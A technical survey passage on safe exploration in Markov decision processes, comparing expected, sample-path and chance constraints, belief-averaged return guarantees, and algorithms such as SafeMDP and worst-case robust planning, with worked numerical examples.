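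Suppose an agent must be at home at least 10% of the time, averaged over runs. It sets out on one risky trip, from which it fails to return with probability 0.8. If it returns, it alternates between home and a neighbouring square for the rest of the run, so it is at home half the time. The average frequency is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which meets the requirement even though the agent never returns in 80% of runs. The requirement guarantees only that the agent keeps coming back in at least 10% of runs, since it can't be at home more than 100% of the time in any run.

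Taking a long-run average does not remove the average over runs. Baumann and colleagues point out that average-reward reinforcement learning averages over time but then still takes an expectation. In their example, a player stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Two tosses turn 100 into 225, 90, 90 or 36 with equal probability, so the mean rises to 110.25 but only one player in four is ahead. As the game goes on, the mean keeps growing by 5% per round while almost every player's wealth shrinks towards zero. Similarly, a minority of runs accounts for all of the 0.1 frequency at home.

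Long-run frequencies have another weakness, which is due to the equations. In the long run the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it, so the usual linear program requires

Σₐ x(s′,a) = Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s,a) x(s,a)

for every state s′, with all the x(s,a) adding up to 1. These balance equations do not mention where the agent starts. Suppose that it starts in a valley with no way out, while home and a yard next to it lie on the hill above. Setting the frequencies to 0.1 for home, 0.1 for the yard and 0.8 for the valley satisfies every equation, with the agent supposedly walking back and forth between home and yard. No run ever gets there.

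The discounted flow equations that Moldovan and Abbeel use do not have this fault. If the agent cannot reach a group of states, that group has no starting mass and no flow into it from outside. Summing the group's flow equations then shows that its total number of visits is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero.

For long-run averages, Atia and colleagues set out a standard repair, which adds a second set of non-negative variables y(s,a) and a second equation for each state:

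Σₐ [x(s′,a) + y(s′,a)] = μ(s′) + Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s,a) y(s,a).

The y variables carry the starting probability μ(s′) through the MDP to the states where the agent settles, and the x variables describe its movements once it has settled. Probability that starts in a state or flows into it must either flow on or settle there. For an unreachable group of states, the inflow comes only from y within the group and cannot exceed the group's total y. So x must be zero throughout the group, which removes the false circulation on the hill.

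The repaired program still allows the first problem because it constrains an average over runs. Its solution can also give state frequencies that differ from those of the policy computed from it. In an example from Atia and colleagues, the agent starts in one state and can settle either there or in another. One solution gives each state a frequency of 0.5. In the first state, staying is the only action with a positive x(s,a), so dividing x(s,a) by the state's total gives the policy "always stay". Under that policy, the agent never leaves the first state, so the second state's frequency is 0 instead of 0.5.

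If there were no way back from the second state, no policy that depends only on the current state could produce the even split. An agent with any fixed positive probability of leaving the first state at each step would eventually leave, and an agent with zero probability would stay. To split the runs evenly, the agent would have to toss a coin once and remember the result. With discounting, however, the policy obtained by division always reproduces the occupancy measure exactly.

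Atia and colleagues handle this by restricting the policies. They identify the groups of states that no policy can leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. In the simplest version of their method, the policy must use every available action in these groups with positive probability. This keeps each group connected, so the policy actually produces the frequencies in the linear program, but the agent sometimes has to take actions that earn nothing. A second version requires only that the agent keep revisiting every state in the groups, which allows higher rewards but needs more complicated constraints.

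These guarantees are still about averages. In one example, an agent is stranded on a large frozen island with two smaller islands nearby. It must spend at least a quarter of its time at sites with logs on the first small island and at least a quarter at such sites on the second. If the agent settles on one small island during a run, it spends no time on the other in the long run, so that run can't meet both requirements.

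### Haviv's example and Bellman's principle

Constraints on averages over runs can also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that if a plan is optimal from the start, the rest of it must be optimal from any state the agent reaches on the way. Dynamic programming relies on this principle to solve a problem by working backwards from its end. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) shows that a constraint on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates the principle.

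*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces his example. From the start, the agent moves to either a first closed class or a state y, each with probability 0.5. At y, it chooses between action a, which leads to a second closed class, and action b, which leads to a third. Each class includes some bad states, and the expected frequency of visits to bad states must not exceed 0.125.

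| Closed class | How the agent gets there | Reward per step | Frequency of bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | By chance | $0 | 0.2 |
| Second | Action a at y | $10 | 0.05 |
| Third | Action b at y | $20 | 0.1 |

From the start, action a gives an expected frequency of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which equals the limit. Action b gives 0.15, which exceeds the limit, as does any mixture that includes b. But an agent that started at y would choose b, because b earns twice as much as a and its frequency there is 0.1, which is within the limit. An agent that reaches y from the start has to forgo this reward because its expected frequency also includes a class that it can no longer enter.

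Chong and colleagues reply that the rest of the plan is optimal, but for a problem with a different limit. The first class exceeds the limit by 0.075. Since the agent is equally likely to go there or to y, the frequency after y has to be 0.075 below the limit to compensate. The remaining limit at y is therefore 0.05, and only action a meets it. They prove more generally that the limit at a state is the original limit minus a correction, which is the average excess elsewhere times the probability of being elsewhere, divided by the probability of being in that state.

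Chong and colleagues doubt that Haviv would be satisfied, and they give their own example in which the revised limit becomes absurd. Someone wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time. If they do not win the lottery, by far the most likely outcome, they live modestly and are broke 20% of the time. The unused part of the limit all passes to the unlikely case in which they win. If the probability of winning is 0.01, the limit after a win is 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.99/0.01 = 10.2. Since no frequency can exceed 1, a winner may squander everything.

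The corridor works the same way, with late recalls in place of lottery wins. An explorer that kept track of its remaining allowance, instead of getting a new one with each plan, would be much more careful on the snow bridges. At δ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99, its allowance after the first crossing would be about 0.0002, far too little for a second. But each step without risk would increase the allowance by a factor of 1/γ. At δ = 0.95, it would exceed 1 after 299 such steps, and the agent could then walk into a pit. Tracking the allowance makes the agent's plans consistent over time, but the constraint they satisfy still permits late traps.

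Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023), in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, object that safety guarantees should not change with past outcomes. They restate Haviv's example as reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, with costs in place of rewards. The numbers 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1 become probabilities of ending in an unsafe state. Their method gives each state its own penalty for exceeding the limit and chooses b at y whether or not the agent starts there, which satisfies Bellman's principle.

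However, an agent that begins at the start and chooses b at y ends in an unsafe state with probability 0.15, above the limit of 0.125 that Misra and colleagues set for the start. At the start, they compare this limit only with the risk of 0.1 from the first class and leave the risk after y to be checked at y. Because the limit applies separately at each state, much as Algorithm 1 applies the safety level separately to each plan, the total risk can exceed it.

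Chong and colleagues also recommend b, but for a different reason. They argue that a constraint should cover only what the agent's decisions can affect. Nothing the agent does at y affects the first class, so they would constrain only the second and third. This is reasonable in Haviv's example, where the agent has no choice at the start. An explorer usually has a choice, because it can stay at home. The risk in the first class then results from setting out, so it should count when the agent decides whether to go.

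### Constraints that hold with probability one

Haviv proposed dropping the expectation and requiring almost every run to satisfy the limit, which is called a sample-path constraint. A good outcome in one run can then no longer make up for a bad outcome in another. The constraint is consistent with Bellman's principle because a policy satisfies it from the start exactly when it satisfies it from every state that the agent can reach.

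In Haviv's example, though, no policy meets a sample-path constraint. Half of all runs enter the first class, where the frequency of bad states is 0.2 whatever the agent does.

Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already compared expected and sample-path constraints on long-run average cost. The two are equivalent for certain classes of MDP, but for many problems they permit different policies and have different optima. Suppose two rooms are joined by a door. Each step in the first room has a reward and a cost of 0, each step in the second has a reward and a cost of 1, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. A limit on the expected cost permits an agent to toss a coin once and then stay in one room forever, but a sample-path constraint rules this out because half of all runs would have an average cost of 1.

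The agent can still earn almost as much while satisfying the stricter constraint. If it goes through the door with the same small probability at every step, every run spends half its time in each room over the long term. If steps spent crossing earn nothing, the average reward is slightly below 0.5 and approaches 0.5 as crossings become rarer. This fits a general result by Ross and Varadarajan for communicating MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If any policy meets the sample-path constraint, some nearly optimal policy that depends only on the current state also meets it. They find such policies by solving a linear program with a varying parameter. If the limit is instead on the expected cost, there may be no nearly optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

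Their second paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, extends the result to MDPs with several closed classes. It divides the states into the largest groups that the agent can keep revisiting and the states the agent only passes through. This suits the problem because a run's long-run average cost depends only on where the run settles. If some policy satisfies the constraint, then for any chosen margin, a policy that depends only on the current state can satisfy it and come within that margin of the best reward.

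Requiring a frequency of 0.1 at home with probability one rules out the agent that fails to return in 80% of runs. It also rules out any agent with a positive probability of entering a trap, since a trapped run has a frequency of zero. The requirement is therefore as demanding as δ = 1, and no agent can meet it where exploring always carries a small chance of disaster. However, a long-run average is unaffected by any finite period, so an agent could be away for a million steps and still meet the requirement.

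Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, considers a discounted loss that must stay below a limit in almost every run. He shows that adding the remaining part of the limit to the state turns this problem into a standard MDP, which can be solved by dynamic programming.

Discounting, however, permits the late trap again, even without an average over runs. In the corridor, let the loss be 1−γ for each step in the pit. A run's discounted loss is then the probability that recall comes after the agent has fallen in. That probability is 0.0495 in every run, so the policy satisfies a limit of 0.05 with probability one.

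### Limits on the share of bad runs

A chance constraint falls between a limit on the average and a guarantee for every run, because it limits the share of runs that may go wrong. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies the requirement that a run's discounted cost stay within a limit d with probability at least 1−δ. Here δ is the permitted share of bad runs, so it works in the opposite direction to the safety level. Whether a run stays within the limit depends on the whole run, so the paper lets the policy use information about the run so far as well as the current state.

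For the two traps, a chance constraint could require the same loss to be at most 0.05 in at least 90% of runs. The agent that jumps with probability 0.0011 per step exceeds 0.05 whenever it falls in by step 298, which happens in about 28% of runs. The constraint therefore rejects a policy that the average permits. The walk to the pit still passes, because discounting within each run keeps its loss within the limit.

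*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) constrains the probability that the agent stays safe throughout a fixed number of steps. The current state alone does not generally show whether a run has stayed safe, but the paper proves that adding memory to the state turns the problem into an ordinary constrained MDP. With a permanent trap, the safety condition needs no extra memory, because an agent that has entered the trap is still there at the end. If the probability of entering a trap within 1,000 steps may be at most 0.1, the walk to the pit is not allowed. The agent next to the trap may jump with a probability of only about 0.0001 per step, roughly a tenth of what the discounted average allows.

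*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of adding up constraint violations when an agent learns over many episodes, each starting afresh. A soft total lets an episode above the required level make up for one below it, while a hard total counts only the shortfalls. If an agent's return probability alternated between 0.8 and 1.0 with a required level of 0.9, the soft total would be zero after every pair of episodes, but the hard total would grow by 0.1 per pair. The paper's method controls cumulative violations but, according to the paper, does not guarantee safety in each episode during learning.

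## What averaging over possible models permits

Suppose that an agent considers ten models equally likely and plans to go down into a valley. In nine of the models, the same path is certain to bring it back up. In the tenth there is no way back. If recall comes at a fixed time after the descent, the return probability is 1 in nine models and 0 in the tenth. The average is 0.9, so the plan is 0.9-safe. But the agent will be in one particular valley, and if the tenth model is the true one, it is lost on every run. (Figures without a named source are again calculations from the definitions.)

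A plan that gives the agent a 0.9 chance of returning, whichever of the ten models is true, has the same average, so the definition of δ-safety does not distinguish between the two plans.

### What the average implies about a single model

Let wₘ be the weight of model m under the belief, and let fₘ be the probability that the agent fails to return in that model, averaged over runs and recall times. A δ-safe policy satisfies

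Σₘ wₘfₘ ≤ 1−δ.

No term in the sum is negative, so each term is at most 1−δ. Hence

fₘ ≤ (1−δ)/wₘ.

The bound is below 1 only if wₘ is greater than 1−δ, so the guarantee is informative about the true environment only if that environment already has a weight above 1−δ in the belief.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) uses the same step in a proof. If d is the smallest weight of any model, an average success probability of at least 1−dε implies a success probability of at least 1−ε in every model. With ten equally likely models, guaranteeing a return probability of 0.9 in each requires an average of δ = 0.99, and guaranteeing 0.98 requires δ = 0.998.

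The argument that limited the share of bad recalls also limits how much of the belief can lie on bad models. Models with a failure probability of ε or more have a total weight of at most (1−δ)/ε. For δ = 0.98:

| Failure probability in a model | Largest total weight of models at least this bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 1 |

With the same figures, a single model with weight 0.1, for example, can have a failure probability of up to 0.2.

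Any one model usually has a tiny weight. A grid world with 90 unseen squares and five possible heights for each has 5⁹⁰, or about 10⁶³, equally likely models, so the bound for a single model is useless. Grouping the models by a fact that affects whether the agent can return gives a more informative bound. If a square is too high to climb in models with a total weight of 0.2, then at δ = 0.98 the average failure probability across those models is at most 0.02/0.2 = 0.1.

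### When the belief is wrong

Suppose environments actually come from a distribution that gives no model more than C times its weight under the belief. Each model's contribution to the average failure probability then grows by a factor of at most C, so the average is at most C(1−δ). At δ = 0.98, this bound is 0.04 for C = 2 and 0.1 for C = 5. It reaches 1 at C = 50, so it guarantees nothing for C of 50 or more.

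If the environment is fixed, the true model has probability 1. Then C = 1/w, where w is that model's weight under the belief, and the result reduces to the earlier bound for a single model. If w is zero, no value of C is large enough, so the result gives no guarantee. The agent could be certain to get lost even under a policy that is 1-safe according to its belief.

The total variation distance gives another bound, which still works if the belief excludes a few environments. Since return probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a policy's average return probabilities under two beliefs differ by at most the distance between the beliefs. Bordais and Raskin prove the same for the best average any policy can achieve. If one environment in a hundred is of a kind the belief excludes, but the belief is otherwise right, the average failure probability at δ = 0.98 is at most 0.03.

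An agent may correct a wrong belief too late to avoid a trap. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies how a wrong initial belief affects algorithms such as Thompson sampling, which draws a model from the current belief at each step and takes the best action in that model. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, starting from a wrong belief changes the expected total reward over H steps by at most 2H² times the total variation distance between the wrong belief and the correct one. Simchowitz and colleagues note that over a very long horizon, the belief only needs to contain a "grain of truth", a tiny positive weight on the true model. This condition guarantees little over a short horizon. A trap effectively makes the horizon short, because an agent that learns about the trap by falling in can no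 longer use what it learned.

More time does not help an agent that never tries the option it is wrong about. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), the agent wrongly believes that risky options almost never have a high success rate. It hardly ever tries one, so it goes on earning about 1/2 per period when it could earn 3/4. Similarly, an explorer that wrongly takes a valley for a trap will stay out and never discover its mistake, unless it can see the valley from a distance. This mistake only limits what it explores, whereas entering a trap it wrongly thinks is safe can mean losing the agent.

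### Independent heights on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows correlations, but in the Mars simulation they assumed that the heights of different squares were independent. Errors in a real height map are probably correlated, because one bad measurement can affect a whole hillside.

The factor C quickly becomes too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose that each of several climbs has a 0.1 probability of being blocked, and that the belief treats them as independent when in fact a single cause blocks all or none of them. For two climbs, the belief gives a probability of 0.01 that both are blocked, while the true probability is 0.1. So C is 10, and the bound on the failure probability at δ = 0.98 is 0.2. For three climbs, C is 100 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The Mars map has 5,000 squares, so C could be far larger there.

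The linear program is much less sensitive to this error than the bound suggests. As with the row of passages, the certified return probability is the same for all beliefs that give each move the same success probability, and it is a valid lower bound for each of them. Within a single plan, the guarantee therefore holds even if the correlations are wrong, provided the success probability of each move is right.

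A planner that computed the exact average would lack this protection. Suppose two climbs lead out of a crater and each is blocked with probability 0.1. An agent that keeps trying both gets out with probability 0.99 if the climbs are independent, but only 0.9 if a single cause blocks both. If the exact planner's belief assumed independence, it would compute 0.99 in either case, while the program certifies 0.8.

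A move's success probability depends on the difference between two heights, so it can be wrong if the belief treats those heights as independent. If errors in neighbouring heights tend to go in the same direction, they partly cancel in the difference, and assuming independence overstates the uncertainty about the slope. For a climb whose expected slope is within the rover's limit, the calculated chance of success is then too low, which errs on the side of caution.

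New observations are more dangerous. Suppose the map is accurate in 90% of regions, where each climb that looks passable is passable with probability 0.99, and poor in the other 10%, where that probability is 0.5. Before the rover tries any climb, each one that looks passable has a 0.94 probability of being passable. If the rover then finds one blocked, it is probably in a poorly mapped region, and the probability for the next climb should fall to 0.57. A belief that treats the climbs as independent leaves it at 0.94. If that next climb is the only way out of a valley, the program certifies a return probability of 0.88 from the valley floor, when the correct value is 0.57.

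Some hazards have zero probability under the belief. In the simulation, slope alone determines whether the rover can make a move. Soft sand that traps the rover on level ground is therefore impossible under every model, so no choice of δ protects against it.

### Arguments for and against the average

The average has a clear meaning for a large number of agents in different environments. If 1,000 rovers each explore a different environment drawn from the belief, and each follows a 0.98-safe policy, then on average at least 980 of them can return. In the ten-model example, if 1,000 agents each enter an independently drawn valley, about 900 can return, with a standard deviation of 9. But if they all enter the same valley, either all of them can return or none can.

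The average also permits exploration that a worst-case rule, which evaluates a plan under the least favourable model, would forbid. In the grid world, a worst-case rule would forbid the journey east, because the return probability is 0.8 on average but 0 in the worst model. It would forbid every journey on Mars, because no move is certain under the Gaussian belief.

A card game from Bordais and Raskin shows that the best strategy on average can fail completely in one of the possible models. A deck holds three cards, two of one type and one of the other. The player draws one card and has to guess which type is duplicated. Guessing the type just drawn is right with probability 2/3 in either deck. Suppose the player initially gives a probability of 3/4 to the deck with two cards of type 2. This probability rises to 6/7 after drawing type 2 and falls only to 3/5 after drawing type 1, so the best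 guess on average is always type 2. That guess is right with probability 3/4, which is 1/12 higher than guessing the type drawn, but it is always wrong in the deck with two cards of type 1.

Bordais and Raskin prove that the best guarantee across all environments equals the best average under the least favourable belief, so how cautious an average is depends on the belief used to compute it. In the card game, the least favourable belief gives the two decks equal weight, and the guarantee and the average are both 2/3.

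The objection to averaging is strongest for a single, irreplaceable agent. It will face only one environment, and good prospects in other possible environments do not help it there. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) similarly points out that a bound on a learning algorithm's average performance under a prior does not show how well the algorithm does on an individual problem.

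However, as with the average over recall times, an operator who really holds the belief has no reason to prefer either of the two plans at the start of this section for a single trip. If the agent has to make ten such trips into the same valley, the plan with the concentrated risk is better, because the agent survives all ten with probability 0.9. If each trip carried a separate risk of 0.1, that probability would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

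There are stronger objections to averaging. The belief may be wrong, in which case the 0.9 reflects only the operator's opinion. The operator can also sometimes remove uncertainty about the model, unlike chance. A better map might show whether the path exists, and the agent could then avoid the one valley in ten that has no exit, but no map would help against a path that gives way at random. The safety constraint counts both risks equally, so it gives the operator no reason to investigate first.

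### How new observations change the judgement

A plan that is safe enough under the initial belief may fail the test once the agent has learned more. In the ten-model example, with δ = 0.9 and home fixed at the top of the valley, suppose the agent descends and then sees something that rules out five of the nine models with a way back. Four of the five remaining models have a way back, so the return probability is now 0.8 and the plan is no longer acceptable.

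The original decision was not a mistake. The agent could just as easily have seen something that ruled out the other five models, including the one without an exit, and the return probability would have risen to 1. The two return probabilities average 0.9. In general, for a given plan, the average of the updated return probabilities equals the original one, so if one observation can raise the probability, another must be able to lower it.

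By this time the agent may have no acceptable policy left. Before the descent it could have stayed at home, but from the valley floor no policy has a return probability above 0.8, so the constraint at δ = 0.9 has no solution. Under the rule in Moldovan and Abbeel's 2011 paper, the agent then ignores exploration and maximises safety alone.

The agent does not necessarily head home under this rule, because the safety objective is the probability that it could return if recalled. If the agent can wait on the valley floor without further risk, waiting and setting off for home both give a probability of 0.8. A designer who wants the agent to return at once has to add a separate instruction.

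Algorithm 1 in Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper has no such rule. Home moves with the agent, so a feasible plan always exists if the agent can safely stay where it is. But this can hide the fact that the agent is trapped. If it has fallen into a pit with no exit, the pit becomes its home, and the program certifies a return probability of 1 for staying there.

### Guarantees for a fixed environment

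Several recent papers look for guarantees that hold in the true environment and not just on average. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of possible models, one of which is correct, without assuming we know which. Averaging the models' predictions of harm works well if most of them agree with the correct model. If most disagree with it, the average can understate the danger, but the highest prediction is never below the correct one.

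They also limit how far learning can mislead the agent about the true model. With probability at least 1−η, the agent's weight on that model never falls below η times its initial value w. Combined with the bound for a single model, this implies that, with the same probability, every plan the agent makes has a failure probability of at most (1−δ)/(ηw) in the true environment. If w and η are both 0.1, the bound at δ = 0.98 is 2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.1 for every plan, δ must be at least 0.999.

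These results again require the true model to have a positive initial weight. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) makes the same assumption about its Bayesian agent and notes that the agent's policy is optimal for the mixture of models, not for the true environment. At random intervals, the agent follows a mentor's policy.

Bengio and colleagues tested a safeguard that rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible model predicts too much harm, and compared it with one that uses the average prediction. Their agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and an option exploded and killed the agent if its reward exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 runs, the averaging safeguard prevented all deaths when the permitted probability of harm was small, but not when it was larger. The first safeguard rejected almost everything if it took even implausible models into account, so the agent rarely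 died but earned little reward. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as averaging. The experiment favoured averaging, because each run drew its environment from the same distribution the agent used as its initial belief.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the true dynamics as fixed but unknown. Its algorithm draws a finite number of models from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and requires the policy to keep its expected cost below a limit, with a margin, in every model. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and the margin covers the remaining difference. In two simulated control tasks, this method stayed within the limit throughout learning, while enforcing the limit only in the mean model led to violations in both.

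The guarantee still depends on prior knowledge, although it does not require the environment to be drawn from the belief. The designer must know a bound on how far the true dynamics can differ from an initial estimate, and at least one policy must be safe for all dynamics within that initial range. Vignola and colleagues state that without such knowledge no policy can be certified as safe. If the bound is too small, the guarantee may not cover the true dynamics, just as a belief may give them zero weight. The limit also applies to the expected cost, so the method still averages over runs, though no longer over models.

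## Stricter guarantees of return and what they require

Averaging over runs becomes unnecessary if chance plays no part in the environment. SafeMDP, the rover algorithm from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assumes that every action has exactly one outcome and that the agent knows what it is. What the agent does not know is which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value g(s), and the agent must never enter a state where this value is below a threshold h. (Figures without a named source are again calculations from the definitions.)

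### How SafeMDP enlarges its safe set

The agent starts in a set of states that it knows to be safe and can move around in freely. It takes noisy measurements of the safety value as it goes. A Gaussian process turns these into an interval of plausible values for every state, including states the agent has not visited. The method also needs a constant L, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. It then repeats four steps:

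1. It classifies a state as safe if the lower end of the interval at some state in the current safe set, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least h.
2. Of the states that pass, it keeps those that the agent can reach in one move from the current safe set.
3. It drops any state from which the agent cannot get back to the current safe set by way of states that passed step 1.
4. The agent takes the shortest safe path to a state where a measurement might enlarge the set, choosing the one with the widest interval, and measures the safety value there.

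Suppose h = 0, L = 1 per square, and the agent has measured only the square at the edge of a safe plateau, where the lower end of the interval is 2.5. A ledge one square away then has a value of at least 1.5, and a ramp two squares away at least 0.5, so both pass step 1. The agent can drop onto the ledge but can get back up only by the ramp. The ledge joins the safe set because every square on the way back has passed. If the lower end at the edge were 1.5 instead, the ledge would still pass but the ramp would not, so the agent would stay on the plateau.

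Moldovan and Abbeel objected to labelling states as safe or unsafe, because risk adds up when it is repeated. That objection does not apply here, where transitions are known and deterministic and a route that leads home once does so every time.

SafeMDP's theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1−η, that every state the agent visits during exploration is safe. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements, the safe set includes every state that any algorithm could classify as safe, up to a chosen accuracy, without visiting an unsafe one. The linear program has no such guarantee of completeness, and Moldovan and Abbeel call their method "potentially sub-optimal".

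The probability 1−η is over noise in the measurements, not over a belief about environments, so the guarantee holds for the true environment. It also covers the entire exploration at once. An agent crossing a series of snow bridges has a single allowance of risk for all of them, whereas under Algorithm 1 it could claim a new one at each bridge. The guarantee requires the designer to know L and a bound on how rough the safety value is. If the ground has a crevasse narrower than these figures allow, the guarantee does not apply.

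### The SafeMDP rover

The theorem requires very wide intervals. They extend c standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where

c² = 2B + 300 · I · ln³(t/η).

Here B is the bound on roughness, t is the number of measurements, and I is the most information that t measurements could provide. The rover experiment used standard deviations of 10 m for the prior on heights and 0.075 m for measurement noise, so I = ½ ln(1 + 10²/0.075²), or about 4.9, for a single measurement. With η = 0.05, c is about 200 for the first measurement and grows with more measurements.

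The experiment used c² = 2, so c was about 1.41. The SafeMDP paper explains that this choice is meant to give safety in each iteration rather than over the whole exploration. If the Gaussian process is right, a climb that only just passes has about a 0.08 probability of being steeper than the threshold. But the threshold was 25 degrees and the rover could climb 30, which left a margin of 5 degrees.

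As in Moldovan and Abbeel's simulation, the rover did not know the terrain in advance. SafeMDP assumes that every move succeeds, whatever the slope, and counts an attempt at too steep a climb as a safety violation, whereas in Moldovan and Abbeel's model such an attempt leaves the rover where it is.

The rover started on fairly level ground, with a hill it could not climb on one side and a crater it could not leave on another. Four other explorers did worse than SafeMDP, which covered over 80% of the safely reachable area:

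| Explorer | Result |
|---|---|
| Checks slopes but not the way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Checks the way back but not slopes | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Moves at random | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Makes both checks but does not look for measurements that could enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

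The second explorer failed because it assumed that every move succeeds, and under that assumption every square has a way back. The comparison is good evidence that an explorer needs both checks, but it used c = 1.41, so it does not test the theorem's guarantee.

### A cheaper estimate

SafeMDP's graph search is fast, but the time needed to update its Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) keep the same conditions for reaching a state and returning from it, but estimate the safety value with a weighted average of nearby measurements. A new measurement changes only the running totals for states within a distance λ of it, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

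Every visited state is provably safe with probability at least 1−η. The transitions must again be deterministic and known, and the designer must know L, but the proof does not require a separate bound on roughness. However, the interval never becomes narrower than Lλ on each side, because averaging over neighbours introduces an error that more data cannot remove.

This error also weakens the guarantee on the final policy. Murali and colleagues bound the loss in discounted reward by 2b/(1−γ), where b must be larger than Lλ. Their experiments used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, so the bound is above 16. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

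On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 squares, one sixth of them unsafe, the paper's method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe state. The timing fits the theory, but a difference of one violation on one map is weak evidence that the paper's method is safer. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states, which cannot be right for a grid with 1,600 squares.

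### Unknown transitions without a failure probability

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. Each action still has only one outcome, and the agent observes it without error. A state is safe if the agent can be sure of returning from it to its starting set, and there is no separate safety value.

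The agent learns about untried actions from a limit on how quickly outcomes change with the state and action. The same action taken in two states a distance d apart leads to states at most L_s·d apart, and two actions a distance e apart taken in the same state lead to states at most L_a·e apart. Each observed transition therefore confines the outcome of every other state-action pair to a region around the observed outcome. The outcomes still possible for a pair are those that lie in all of its regions.

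A state joins the safe set if it has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the safe set. The algorithm repeats this until no more states qualify. The agent then takes only actions whose possible outcomes are all in that set. If the constants are right, the agent is certain to be able to get home from every state it visits.

Much depends on the constants. Suppose an agent moves along a row of numbered squares. It can already move freely among squares −5 to 1, and it knows that going west from square 1 leads to square 0. With L_s = 1, going west from square 2 must lead to square −1, 0 or 1. These squares are all safe, so square 2 joins the safe set.

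Now suppose there is a cliff between squares 1 and 2 that the agent can drop down but not climb. Going west from square 2 then leaves the agent at 2, while going west from square 1 takes it to 0. These outcomes are two squares apart, so L_s must be at least 2. With L_s = 2, going west from square 2 could lead anywhere from −2 to 2. That range includes square 2 itself, which is not yet safe, so square 2 never joins the set. A designer who cannot rule out cliffs has to use the larger constant everywhere, and the agent then never leaves its starting set, even if the ground is flat.

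Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that jump along a line. In the first environment, mud shortens the jumps, and a robot more than 9 units from the centre cannot move at all. The initial safe set extended 3 units either way, out of a possible 8.8. Choosing actions at random stranded the robot in the mud after a few jumps. The method chooses the safe action that most reduces total uncertainty about outcomes per step needed to reach it. It enlarged the safe set more efficiently than choosing among safe actions at random, and more efficiently than a greedy rule that chose the action with the largest expected gain in safe states. The greedy rule did well at first but later fell behind even random choice among safe actions.

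In the second environment, the hills far from the centre are too steep to climb back over. The greedy rule extended the safe set to 6.2 on one side but only to 1.7 on the other. From the 220th action until the test ended at the 2,000th, the agent stayed between 6.1 and 6.2 from the centre. The proposed method again did best, though after 600 actions it had not found the whole safe set, which extends to 6.6. Random jumps caused no crash here because they were short and the slopes led back towards the centre.

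The hills in this environment get steeper without limit, so no single constant L_s is valid everywhere. The value Bıyık and colleagues used, 1.4, holds within about 7.5 of the centre, which covers the whole safe region.

The amount of computation is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The muddy environment had 101 sampled positions, and covering three dimensions at the same resolution would require over a million.

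### Worst-case planning over a set of models

The method of Bıyık and colleagues is a form of worst-case planning, because it prepares for every outcome that the data allow. More generally, let U(s,a) be a set of possible next-state distributions for action a in state s. The best return probability that the agent can guarantee satisfies v(s₀) = 1 and, for every other state,

v(s) = maxₐ min_{P in U(s,a)} Σₛ′ P(s′) v(s′).

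This works if the uncertainty is independent, meaning that choosing a distribution from one set does not restrict the choice from any other. The worst distribution for each state-action pair can then be found separately, so dynamic programming can compute v almost as it would in a known MDP. Moldovan and Abbeel cite a 2005 method by Nilim and El Ghaoui that relies on this kind of independence.

When one unknown fact affects several states, treating the uncertainty in each state as independent adds models that cannot occur. Suppose there are two ways home from the field, exactly one is open, and an agent that tries the wrong one ends up back in the field. It can then try the other, so it gets home in both models. With independent uncertainty, the adversary can close both ways at once, and the guaranteed return probability falls to 0. If each way is equally likely to be open, the linear program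 also certifies 0, because it subtracts 0.5 per attempt and the agent needs two attempts on average in the mean model.

The loss can also be partial. Suppose one of five snow bridges on the way home is weak and collapses with probability 0.1, while the other four are sound. The return probability is 0.9 whichever bridge is weak. An adversary who can weaken all five reduces it to 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

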